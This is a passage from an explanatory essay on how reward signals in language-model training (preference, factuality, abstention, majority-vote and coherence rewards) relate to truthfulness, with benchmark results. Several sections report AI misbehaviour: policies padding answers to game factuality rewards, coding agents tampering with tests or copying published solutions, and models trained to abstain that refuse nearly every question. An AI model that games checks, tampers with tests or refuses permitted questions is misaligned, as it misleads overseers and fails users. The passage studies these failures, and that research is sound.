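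The preference stage at least failed to repair the damage. This may be because the reward model ranked only 69% of held-out comparisons correctly, or because its training data wasn't designed to distinguish misconceptions from facts. Small models also have little accuracy to lose, since guessing would get 20 to 25% of these questions right. TruthfulQA is well suited to separating consensus from correspondence because its wrong options are often popular beliefs, but the result of this experiment can't be attributed to either.

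### Why chat models can still be more truthful than base models

Preference training may make larger models more truthful. A base model learns to continue text that includes myths, jokes and fiction, so a false continuation may be a good prediction. GPT-4 and Claude 3 were more truthful than their base models after developers fine-tuned them for accuracy, partly through RLHF. This improvement would be harder to explain if preference rewards favoured only plausibility.

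In an early measurement from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the trained models gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks that should be answered only from the supplied text, they made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These gains include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, so they have the same confound as Li and colleagues' losses. Still, they show that the preference stage doesn't have to leave a model less truthful than it started. The 72% accuracy in Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment is better evidence of the reward's contribution, because they measured the gain from reinforcement learning alone.

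Both TruthfulQA results can be right. OpenAI's models were much larger, its raters had explicit instructions about truthfulness, and the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. A larger model is more likely to have learned both the myth and its correction, so training can make it give the correction more often without having to teach it the fact.

On one account, fine-tuning changes which sources a model draws on. When the model answers without writing out any reasoning, its answer reflects many pretraining documents, especially relevant ones that resemble the kinds of source that led to truthful answers in fine-tuning. It probably doesn't weigh the evidence. On the Great Wall question, encyclopedias and astronomy pages would count for more than repetitions of the story, so the model would answer no without comparing the Wall's width with the limits of eyesight.

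The account is partly speculative, but it casts doubt on inferring correspondence from a truthful policy. Something like a weighted vote among reliable sources would usually give the right answer, and could do better than most people, but it would fail where nearly all the sources share a mistake. The standard such training encourages would then be closer to informed consensus than to correspondence, even though the two agree on most questions. When a model reasons in writing, its answer is more likely to depend on a calculation or an argument, although the written reasoning doesn't always determine the answer.

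### How often current models guess

A truthful model should also detect when it can't answer correctly. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer. According to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, the test's "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't correct, including refusals. In effect, it measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer.

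In the tests accompanying Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions whose answers it didn't know. The firm's late-October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each knew the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, one with a rate of 59% would give 236 wrong answers, while one with a rate of 4% would give 16 and decline the other 384.

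Such a wide spread among leading models suggests that guessing depends heavily on choices made in training. Google's results over time also suggest this. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its successor's rate was 38 points lower. Gemini 4's rates are much lower still. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so the comparison is approximate, but a revision is unlikely to account for a change this large.

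The figures don't isolate the effect of the reward model. The companies use different base models, fine-tuning examples and mixtures of rewards, and they publish too little about any of these to show which matters most. Raters' preference for assertive answers could push a policy toward guessing, and ordinary knowledge tests could too. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that when tests don't penalize wrong answers, developers have a reason to train models that attempt every question. A reward for abstaining would discourage guessing, perhaps even if the preference reward still favored confident answers.

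A low guessing rate doesn't show a high regard for truth either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate listed in *AA-Omniscience* is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts accuracy and guessing as separate components of its overall index.

Hallucination rates also depend strongly on the test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's own measure, which isn't limited to such questions, Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in early versions of the launch announcement and 2% in a later one.

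## Rewards built to check facts

Raters often miss errors, and so do reward models trained on their choices. Developers can instead check an answer against a reference answer or retrieved documents and reward the policy if the answer passes. This is called a factuality reward, and it can replace the preference score or be added to it.

### Where factuality rewards stand in current training

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the company's reasoning model, describes a mixture of three kinds of reward. A reward model trained only on human preferences scores general quality. Language models acting as judges score particular points, usually from a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should do. Programs check mechanical requirements, such as a word limit.

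For factual questions, Microsoft AI prepares a reference label for every training example in advance, using a model that retrieves documents and checks the label against them. A judge then grades each of the policy's answers for correctness and confidence. Confident correct answers get the highest reward, followed by hesitant correct ones. Declining to answer is neutral, and confident errors get the largest penalty. By contrast, Hosking's crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive answers.

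If developers simply add a factuality reward to a preference score, a high preference score can outweigh a low factuality reward. Microsoft AI had this problem with safety, where 87.8% of the answers that broke its policy still got at least 3 from the reward model, on what appears to be a five-point scale. It now gives such answers the minimum reward, however well written they are. The same reasoning applies to a well-written answer with a serious factual error.

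DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has dropped conventional reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rule-based programs or test cases to score answers that are easy to check, and rubrics for the rest. The policy network grades answers against the rubrics and is also trained to grade. If the policy has learned a misconception, it will probably miss the same misconception in an answer unless the rubric mentions it.

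Rubrics aren't necessarily a source of facts. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash write the points that an answer should cover, with reference evidence attached where it is available. A point without evidence depends on what one of the two models learned in training. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that rubrics can make a judge worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the accurate answer on 69.1% of RewardBench 2's factual questions without a rubric and on 65.0% with rubrics it had written itself. Yue and colleagues mainly blame writing a rubric from the question alone, before seeing the answers. General grading instructions developed from 100 examples per subject area raised the figure to 84.4%.

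There is some evidence that preference and correctness rewards work better together. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to answer search queries at Tencent. On 94 difficult queries, the untrained policy gave 48 answers without an incorrect sentence. Training raised this to 53 with a preference reward, 50 with a correctness reward and 59 with both. On 100 easier questions from a public dataset, the figure rose from 66 to 76, 84 and 86 respectively. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The differences on the difficult set are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

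### From a long answer to a score

A judge can compare a one-line answer with an answer key, but a biography may contain thirty claims and have no key. In the usual method, a language model first splits the text into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. A search tool then looks up passages for each claim. VeriScore, a widely used version, takes ten web search results per claim. A language model then labels each claim as supported or unsupported by its passages. If the passages support $S$ of the $T$ claims, the answer's precision is $S/T$.

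Precision alone is easy to exploit, because an answer with one safe claim scores 1. Researchers therefore also measure recall and combine the two in a harmonic mean called F1. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target $K$, capped at 1. With a target of 20, an answer with one supported claim and no others has a precision of 1 but an F1 of 0.095.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examine a reward called FactGRPO, which tries to prevent short answers in another way:

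$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_1 \log(1+S) + \lambda_2 J$$

Here $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. In the released settings, $\lambda_1$ is 0 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.1, so nearly all of the reward comes from the first term.

An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 gets 18/21, or 0.857, from that term. If the policy adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the term rises to 28/31, or 0.903. Ordinary precision, which lacks the extra 1 in the denominator, would also rise, from 0.900 to 0.933. Any score based on the share of supported claims has this weakness, because adding true claims lowers the proportion of errors even if they are irrelevant.

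Losing the judge's 0.1 bonus would be enough to discourage the padding in this example, but a policy that knows nothing about the subject has little chance of earning the bonus anyway. When Amatya and colleagues asked their FactGRPO model for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term. An admission of ignorance alone would have scored 0 because it contains no claims.

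FactGRPO's first term could also favour the wrong answer about the Great Wall. Suppose a checker finds two claims in the plain true answer and supports both, for a score of 2/3, or 0.67. It finds six claims in the elaborate false answer and supports all but the conclusion, for a score of 5/7, or 0.71. Precision would rank the two answers correctly, at 1 and 0.83, but it penalises the false conclusion no more than an error about shadows.

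A stricter reward avoids both problems. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if all of it is factually correct and 0 otherwise, so padding adds a risk of error without raising the reward. In tests on Qwen3 reasoning models, this reward reduced hallucination rates in open-ended writing by 39.3%, much more than rewards based on the share of supported claims did.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes this reward's checker as looking for contradictions between the answer and the retrieved documents. This is a weaker requirement than having the documents support the answer. If the plain answer cited Harmon and Liu's invented article, the checker might find no document that contradicts the citation, and the answer would pass.

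Checkers also make mistakes, and a wrong verdict rewards the policy for a false claim or penalizes it for a true one. *FARCA* (2026) tries to reduce this effect by weighting each verdict by its estimated reliability before averaging. It checks the claims in the policy's written reasoning and separately rewards a correct final answer.

### Rewards for declining to answer

If a reward gives +1 for a correct answer and –1 for anything else, the policy should always guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0 for declining. A policy with probability $p$ of being right then expects $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ from an attempt, so it should answer only if $p$ is above one half. KnowRL, another recent method, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and –1 for an error. An attempt then earns $3p - 1$ on average, which beats declining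 only if $p$ is above two thirds. Developers can therefore use the reward values to choose how sure a policy should be before it answers.

The table gives Wei and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model answered without documents. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
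| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| +1 if correct, –1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| +1 if correct, 0 if declined, –1 if wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-level reward produced the most correct answers and the most errors. The three-level reward removed more than half of the untrained model's errors and lowered accuracy by about one point, so the model must have had some usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong. When the model could read retrieved documents, the three-level reward raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut errors from 54.1% to 18.8%. These results are strong evidence that rewards can change how often a model guesses, though researchers dispute whether incentives explain hallucination in general.

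KnowRL's results show how easily a policy can refuse too many questions. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100% of questions. It kept answering only when they both fine-tuned it on examples first and used the lower learning rate from the KnowRL paper.

The model released by KnowRL's developers also declines most questions. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it refused 93%, compared with 10% for the model it started from. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was higher, at 5.7% (2 of 35) compared with 2.0% (9 of 449). Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, which is a real benefit to anyone who would have believed them. Under TruthRL's scoring, the KnowRL model does far better than the original, but a model that refused every question would score higher still.

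### Five methods on the same tests

Developers of factuality rewards usually test them on different models and questions, so their published gains are hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of five methods and ran the same tests on the resulting models.

FLAME ranks the answers in each pair by factual precision and trains on the pairs with DPO. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. FactGRPO uses the formula above. KnowRL and FAITH both score short answers. Before scoring, FAITH samples the model repeatedly to estimate whether it can answer correctly and adds that estimate to the prompt.

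The tests were 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 requests for biographies and 253 other fact-seeking instructions. VeriScore checked the long answers. A language model then identified irrelevant claims, and Amatya and colleagues recalculated precision without giving credit for them.

| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Biography precision | After relevance filter | Precision on other instructions | After relevance filter |
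|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

None of the methods improved on the untrained model overall. On SimpleQA, every version got between 3% and 5% right. FAITH's biographies had the highest precision only because they were about three words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average. The only other statistically significant gain was 1.7 points in FactGRPO's F1 on biographies after the relevance filter, and it stopped being significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the target from 20 claims to 23.

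True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of such claims. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. Their evidence shows that the reward can be hacked, but not that the policy learned to hack it. FactGRPO's 36% was the lowest share among the methods that wrote full answers, and the highest was 46%. Its average reward also rose by only 0.014 during training, too little to suggest that the policy had learned to exploit the reward.

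Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the other instructions, for every model that wrote full answers. These figures are upper limits because the filter also removed some relevant claims. When two of the researchers labelled 300 sampled claims, they agreed with the filter on nearly all the claims it kept but on only 55% of those it removed.

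The study's limits matter most for FactGRPO. Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. FactGRPO's developers report that biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, and this run was too short to refute that result. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once, on one fairly small model, and some original components were unavailable.

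A few gains survived under conditions closer to the original ones. FLAME, retrained on a 70-billion-parameter model, beat standard training by 2.6 points on biographies, compared with a published gain of 5.6. FactAlign's released model beat its base model by 2.7 points, but a version retrained on a smaller model scored 2.6 points below its own base model. The five reproduced methods didn't include TruthRL or the all-or-nothing reward. The reproduction gives good reason to doubt published gains from claim checking, especially when nobody has measured relevance, but it doesn't show that factuality rewards can't work.

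### Reward models trained on true and false statements

Looking up every claim during training is also expensive. Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks, argues that human experts and language models with web search are both too slow and costly for reinforcement learning at scale. Microsoft AI reduces this cost by preparing its labels in advance. Another option is to train a reward model on statements known to be true or false, so that it can score new text without looking anything up.

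Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained such reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* and found that they usually leaned left. They trained models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, science questions, claims from Wikipedia, and very obvious facts and falsehoods. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

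The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three reward models trained on human preferences also leaned left. But the direction varied by topic. In the regression for the models trained on truth, left-leaning statements scored 0.23 points higher on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored 0.15 points higher on the death penalty.

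Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other training datasets, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also tested whether wording could explain the lean, since false answers and right-leaning statements might share features such as more negatives. A simple model using only short word sequences showed a similar lean on the obvious facts but no clear match on the other three datasets, so wording probably explains only part of the result.

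Left-leaning statements might also contain more true claims on some topics, such as climate change. But correspondence to ordinary facts doesn't explain a gap on statements that say only what a government ought to do. The reward models may instead have inherited an association between scientific writing and left-leaning positions from pretraining, where the two may occur together on some topics. Christian's experiments make this plausible, since reward models trained on identical comparisons still kept some of their base models' values. GPT-3.5 could also have written the left-leaning statements more convincingly, and Fulay and colleagues warn that generated statements can carry biases.

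A useful control would be to train the same models with the labels reversed, so that false answers score higher. The lean should reverse if the models had linked truth with left-leaning statements, and stay if it came from the base model. The result already shows that labels for truth don't guarantee a reward that depends only on truth, but until someone runs this control, it's unclear which other property the reward models picked up.

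### Agreement with documents and agreement with the facts

A checker finds support for a claim by comparing one text with another. If its score measured correspondence, replacing one set of reliable documents with another shouldn't change the score, because the facts stay the same. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the ranking of the methods changed.

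However, the two sources seldom disagreed about whether a claim was true. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web pages supported, but nearly all the claims it did support also had web support. Most of the fall therefore comes from what Wikipedia leaves out. The checker treats a true claim that no page mentions the same as a false one, so training a policy on this reward would favor well-documented facts over obscure ones.

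The two researchers who checked VeriScore's labels also judged only whether the retrieved evidence supported each claim, deliberately setting aside their own knowledge. Where they agreed, they confirmed VeriScore's label for 97% of the claims it had marked as supported and 65% of those it had marked as unsupported. These figures measure how accurately VeriScore judges whether the documents support a claim, not how often the documents are right.

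Ma and colleagues try to separate the two by having one annotator mark whether each sentence agrees with the supplied documents and another mark whether it is correct. They give the example of an answer that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, based on a document that gives 1949 as the year of publication. The example is imperfect, since a careful reader would see that the document doesn't give the year he wrote the book. The distinction is still sound, because an outdated page can fully support a false answer. To find such errors, the second annotator can check the answer against more text by searching the web and consulting reference works.

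Part of *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures correctness differently, by testing diagnoses of heart patients against the diagnosis codes in their hospital records. It separately measures whether the evidence in each case supports the model's reasoning. Before training, 26.0% of GPT-oss-20B's diagnoses were correct although the evidence seemed to contradict the reasoning, slightly more than the 24.9% that were correct and supported. Some of these apparent contradictions may be errors by the model that compares the reasoning with the evidence. Rewarding support and correctness together raised the share of correct, supported diagnoses from 31.8% to 61.6% for Llama 3.2 3B.

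A claim-checking reward therefore applies a standard closest to coherence with a trusted body of text. The answer is checked against the retrieved pages, and a conflict never counts against a page. In the coherence theory that Blanshard defended, by contrast, every belief in the system helps to test the others. If the pages repeat one another, the reward's standard is hard to distinguish from consensus among the people who wrote them.

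Encyclopedias report the Great Wall's width because people have measured it, so agreement with an encyclopedia is usually a sign that an answer is true. It is a much better sign than a confident tone, which is easy to add to a false answer. But its reliability depends on how the encyclopedia's pages were written, and the reward reflects that only through the choice of sources.

Running a program tests a claim more directly. If the policy claims that its program sorts a list, a computer can run the program on a list and check the order. The reward then depends on what the program does, so it follows the correspondence theory for the cases tested. The reward can still be wrong about other cases, as it was when Wen's policies passed two easy tests and failed others.

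The policy can also interfere with the check. Microsoft AI found coding agents that searched the internet or the project's history for the published solution, and others that tampered with the tests. A copied solution may still be a working program, but tampered tests pass whether or not the program works, so the reward no longer depends on the facts.

A program that verifies formal proofs instead checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This is entailment, the strictest relation that coherentists have proposed, and in mathematics it is enough to establish a theorem from its axioms. But if someone translates the original problem into formal language incorrectly, the policy may earn the reward by proving a different theorem.

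Most claims in a chatbot's answer concern things outside the computer, so neither method can settle them alone. To check whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a program could do the arithmetic, but the Moon's distance, the limit of human eyesight and the width of the Wall would have to come from documents.

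## Rewards built from majority vote and internal consistency

A factuality reward needs a reference answer or a reliable document, and for many hard problems developers have neither. Some developers have tried rewards that use only language models' answers. One favours the answer a model gives most often, which is a consensus criterion. Another favours answers that fit together, which is a coherence criterion. Because developers chose these criteria deliberately, we know in advance which standard each reward applies and can see when following it leads to truth. We can then check whether reward models trained on preferences fail in the same ways.

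### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model attempts each question many times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Attempts that gave this answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so training makes the model give it more often.

Training on majority votes can improve a model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, trained Qwen3 1.7B on 40 problems from a school mathematics competition. A single attempt was right 46.1% of the time before training and 56.1% after training on majority votes. Training on the real answers raised the figure to 64.6%. Majority votes are a good guide in mathematics because the many possible mistakes tend to lead to different numbers, while correct solutions all arrive at the same one.

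The method fails when the wrong attempts reach the same answer. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 18 of 32 attempts give the same wrong answer and get the reward, while 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. Under the KL-penalty formula with $1/\beta = 1$, the popular wrong answer's share would rise from 56% to 78%, and the right answer's would fall from 31% to 16%. Repeating the step from the new policy would bring the shares to about 90% and 7%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a false but popular answer gains votes in each round. Under majority vote, the leading answer earns the full reward however small its lead, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons would give the two answers similar scores if the vote was close.

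Shen and colleagues also audited the rewards in a training run with Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. In the last 15 updates, 94.2% of the rewards were correct. Of the errors, 82% were rewarded wrong answers and the rest were unrewarded right answers, so fewer than 5% of attempts were wrong answers that earned a reward. Reward accuracy had been 94.7% at the start, so training hadn't made the votes any more reliable.

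Their runs with Llama 3.1 8B went much worse. Of the attempts that earned a reward, 29% were wrong on MATH500 and 48% were wrong on the competition problems. After majority-vote training on MATH500, the model got at least one of 32 attempts right on 67.0% of problems, compared with 91.6% after training on the real answers. The reward had apparently trained the model to stop giving many correct answers that were in the minority.

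More votes wouldn't fix this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. A small number of attempts may not reveal the model's most likely answer, and that answer may itself be wrong. Extra attempts reduce only the first kind of error, and a wrong majority is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Shen and colleagues provided such supervision by training a checker on a different, smaller set of problems with known answers and letting it overrule the vote. For Llama on MATH500, this raised reward accuracy from 75.7% to 96.1%.

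### Juries of different models

A model that attempts a problem 32 times may well make the same mistake 32 times. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) instead took one answer from each of four models by different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer was selected. All four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right.

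The classic objection to consensus theories is that everyone may share an error. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the jury was unanimous but marked wrong on six. Liu attributes two of these to the grading, which rejected correct answers because of how the jurors had written them. In another case, the jurors gave an enthalpy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram, which is more a mismatch of units than a false belief. The clearest shared error was on a question about a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, where all four models made the same modelling assumption and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

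The jurors were unanimous on just 26 of the 198 questions, and the original grading marked six of those answers wrong. That is 3% of all the questions but nearly a quarter of the unanimous answers. Correcting the two grading mistakes lowers the latter share to about 15%. In mathematics, Liu reports no unanimous errors on 530 problems, but the same paper also gives rates of 0.4% on MATH-500, or about two problems, and 4% on a set of olympiad problems. Shared errors in mathematics are therefore rare but probably not absent.

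Liu derives a formula for how often they should occur. Suppose that $M$ jurors have an average accuracy of $a$, that $\rho$ is the correlation between two jurors' errors, and that a juror who is wrong gives one particular tempting answer with probability $s$. Then

$$P(\text{all give the same wrong answer}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The product is the probability that every juror is wrong. For four jurors who are each right 70% of the time, it would be 0.8% if their errors were independent. It rises to 11% at a correlation of 0.47, the average Liu measured between models from different developers, and to 18% at 0.68, the average for repeated attempts by one model. The harm this does depends on $s$. At a correlation of 0.47, all four jurors agree on a wrong answer 0.7% of the time if $s$ is 0.5, but 7.5% if $s$ is 0.9.

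Adding jurors therefore helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges. By the usual formula, ten such judges are equivalent to $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21)$, or about 3.5, independent ones. An unlimited number would be equivalent to only $1/0.21$, or fewer than five. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors are more highly correlated.

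Liu also trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on its own solutions, using the votes of a jury of three other models to choose which ones. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points when Liu used the model's own majority vote instead and 5.5 when Liu used the answer key. For a 7B model, however, the jury's votes (8.5 points) were no better than the model's own (9.0). Liu trained each version only once.

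### Famous wrong answers

Models can share errors because their training data all contains more about some names than others. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied the fame of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, measured by Wikipedia page views. The correct answer to one question was Marie de' Medici, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the more famous Marguerite of Valois. When every wrong option was more famous than the right one, this model picked one of the two most famous options 66% of the time.

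That figure exaggerates the effect on accuracy. DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 31.1% of those questions correctly, almost the same as its 31.2% with randomly chosen wrong options. Abdallah and colleagues also report a strong negative correlation between being right and choosing a famous option, but much of it follows from their design, in which the right answer is always the least famous option. A better test compares accuracy on the same questions when the right answer is the least famous option and when it is the most famous. Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% when it was the least famous and 44.9% when it was the most famous, so fame made almost no difference overall. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 58.7% to 67.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55.4% to 64.6%.

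A difference of about nine points is enough to tip some jury votes. But page views measure how familiar a name is, not how many people accept a claim. A model can favor the name Marguerite of Valois even if nobody believes she is the right answer, much as some of the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested gave higher scores to common words. If the models in a jury favor the same famous name, they could agree on an answer that no group of people ever accepted.

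### Labels that fit together

Internal coherence maximisation labels a set of claims as true or false without an answer key. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for the labels with the highest value of

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $P$ is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to that label given the other labelled claims. $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I$, labelling everything "true" could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

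The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if $U$ rises, and occasionally even if $U$ falls, so that it doesn't get stuck with early mistakes.

Training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones, both on school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result, from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, is particularly good evidence that coherence can lead to truth. Labels based on common beliefs would also have been consistent, but the search evidently didn't settle on them.

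Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to label 5,000 comparisons for a reward model, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus gave these scores, so they measure how far the two reward models agree and provide little evidence about truth.

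Russell objected to coherence theories on the grounds that many systems of statements are consistent and most of them are false. Wen and colleagues built a small example of this problem by counting the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one in each pair. Their method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems suggested that rule.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying failure than missing a private taste, which no method could have guessed. Canavan and colleagues took political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning, and asked Llama 3.1 8B to sort them by accuracy. Most of the methods they tried, including contrast-consistent search and a less compute-intensive relative of internal coherence maximisation,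 sorted the statements by leaning instead. Sorting by leaning is perfectly consistent, and leaning was the most salient pattern for the model. Canavan and colleagues point out that earlier test sets often contained no feature more salient than truth. The good result on TruthfulQA may have depended on this.

### Coherence under a prior

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work at all. They take one answer to each of a set of questions and define the coherence of the whole set as its log-probability under a language model, which they call the prior:

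$$\chi(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \dots + \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

For example, suppose we ask two hypothetical models whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and whether the eye can pick out a line ten metres wide at that distance. The correct answer to both questions is no. The table gives the probability that each model assigns to each pair of answers.

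| Wall visible? | Ten-metre line visible? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 45% | 35% |
| Yes | No | 30% | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 5% |

If model A answers the questions separately, it says yes to the first (55%) and no to the second (75%), which makes little sense. The most coherent pair is no and no, so optimising coherence corrects the misconception. With model B, the most coherent pair is yes and yes, two false answers that support each other well.

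Qiu and colleagues answer Russell's objection by appealing to the prior. A pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of text, so most false systems conflict with something in that text and get a low probability. They require the true set of answers to be more coherent under the prior than an average set drawn from it. This condition seems necessary for their guarantee, but it doesn't ensure that the true set is the most coherent. Under model B, the true pair has a coherence of –1.51, which is above the average of –1.58 but below the false pair's –1. The true system is the most coherent only if the prior assigns the whole system a higher probability than any rival.

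They also prove that the best prior, meaning the one that gives the highest worst-case bound on accuracy, is the one closest to the distribution that produces the correct answers. They recommend a pretrained model as the nearest available approximation. This step is weak because pretraining text records what people have written, which may not be correct. Coherentists who restrict the system to things people believe have much the same problem.

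The experiments show both outcomes. When Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in light of one another, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers took on the tone of the emotional ones without becoming more informative, and an answer about photosynthesis eventually included "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose the setup where this effect was clearest.

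### Comparison with reward models trained on preferences

Reward models trained on preferences share the main weakness of majority votes, since adding raters with the same misconception only confirms it. Like internal coherence maximisation, they can also learn a pattern that is easier to detect than truth, such as political leaning or length. Some reward models respond to consistency within an answer, as Xu's mathematical experiments showed.

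Much of the other behaviour of preference-trained reward models fits neither majority agreement nor internal consistency. A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so adding headings, jargon or an invented reference to a finished solution doesn't change it, whereas headings and jargon often raise a preference-trained model's score. A conventional reward model also can't use coherence across many questions as its standard, because it scores each answer without access to the policy's other answers.

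Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions and convincing wrong ones to groups of related mathematics problems. When a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, scored the solutions individually, it gave the wrong ones higher probabilities. But a measure of how well the solutions in each group predicted one another favoured the honest ones. GPT-5 wrote the errors on request, so it's unclear whether this measure would also detect ordinary mistakes.

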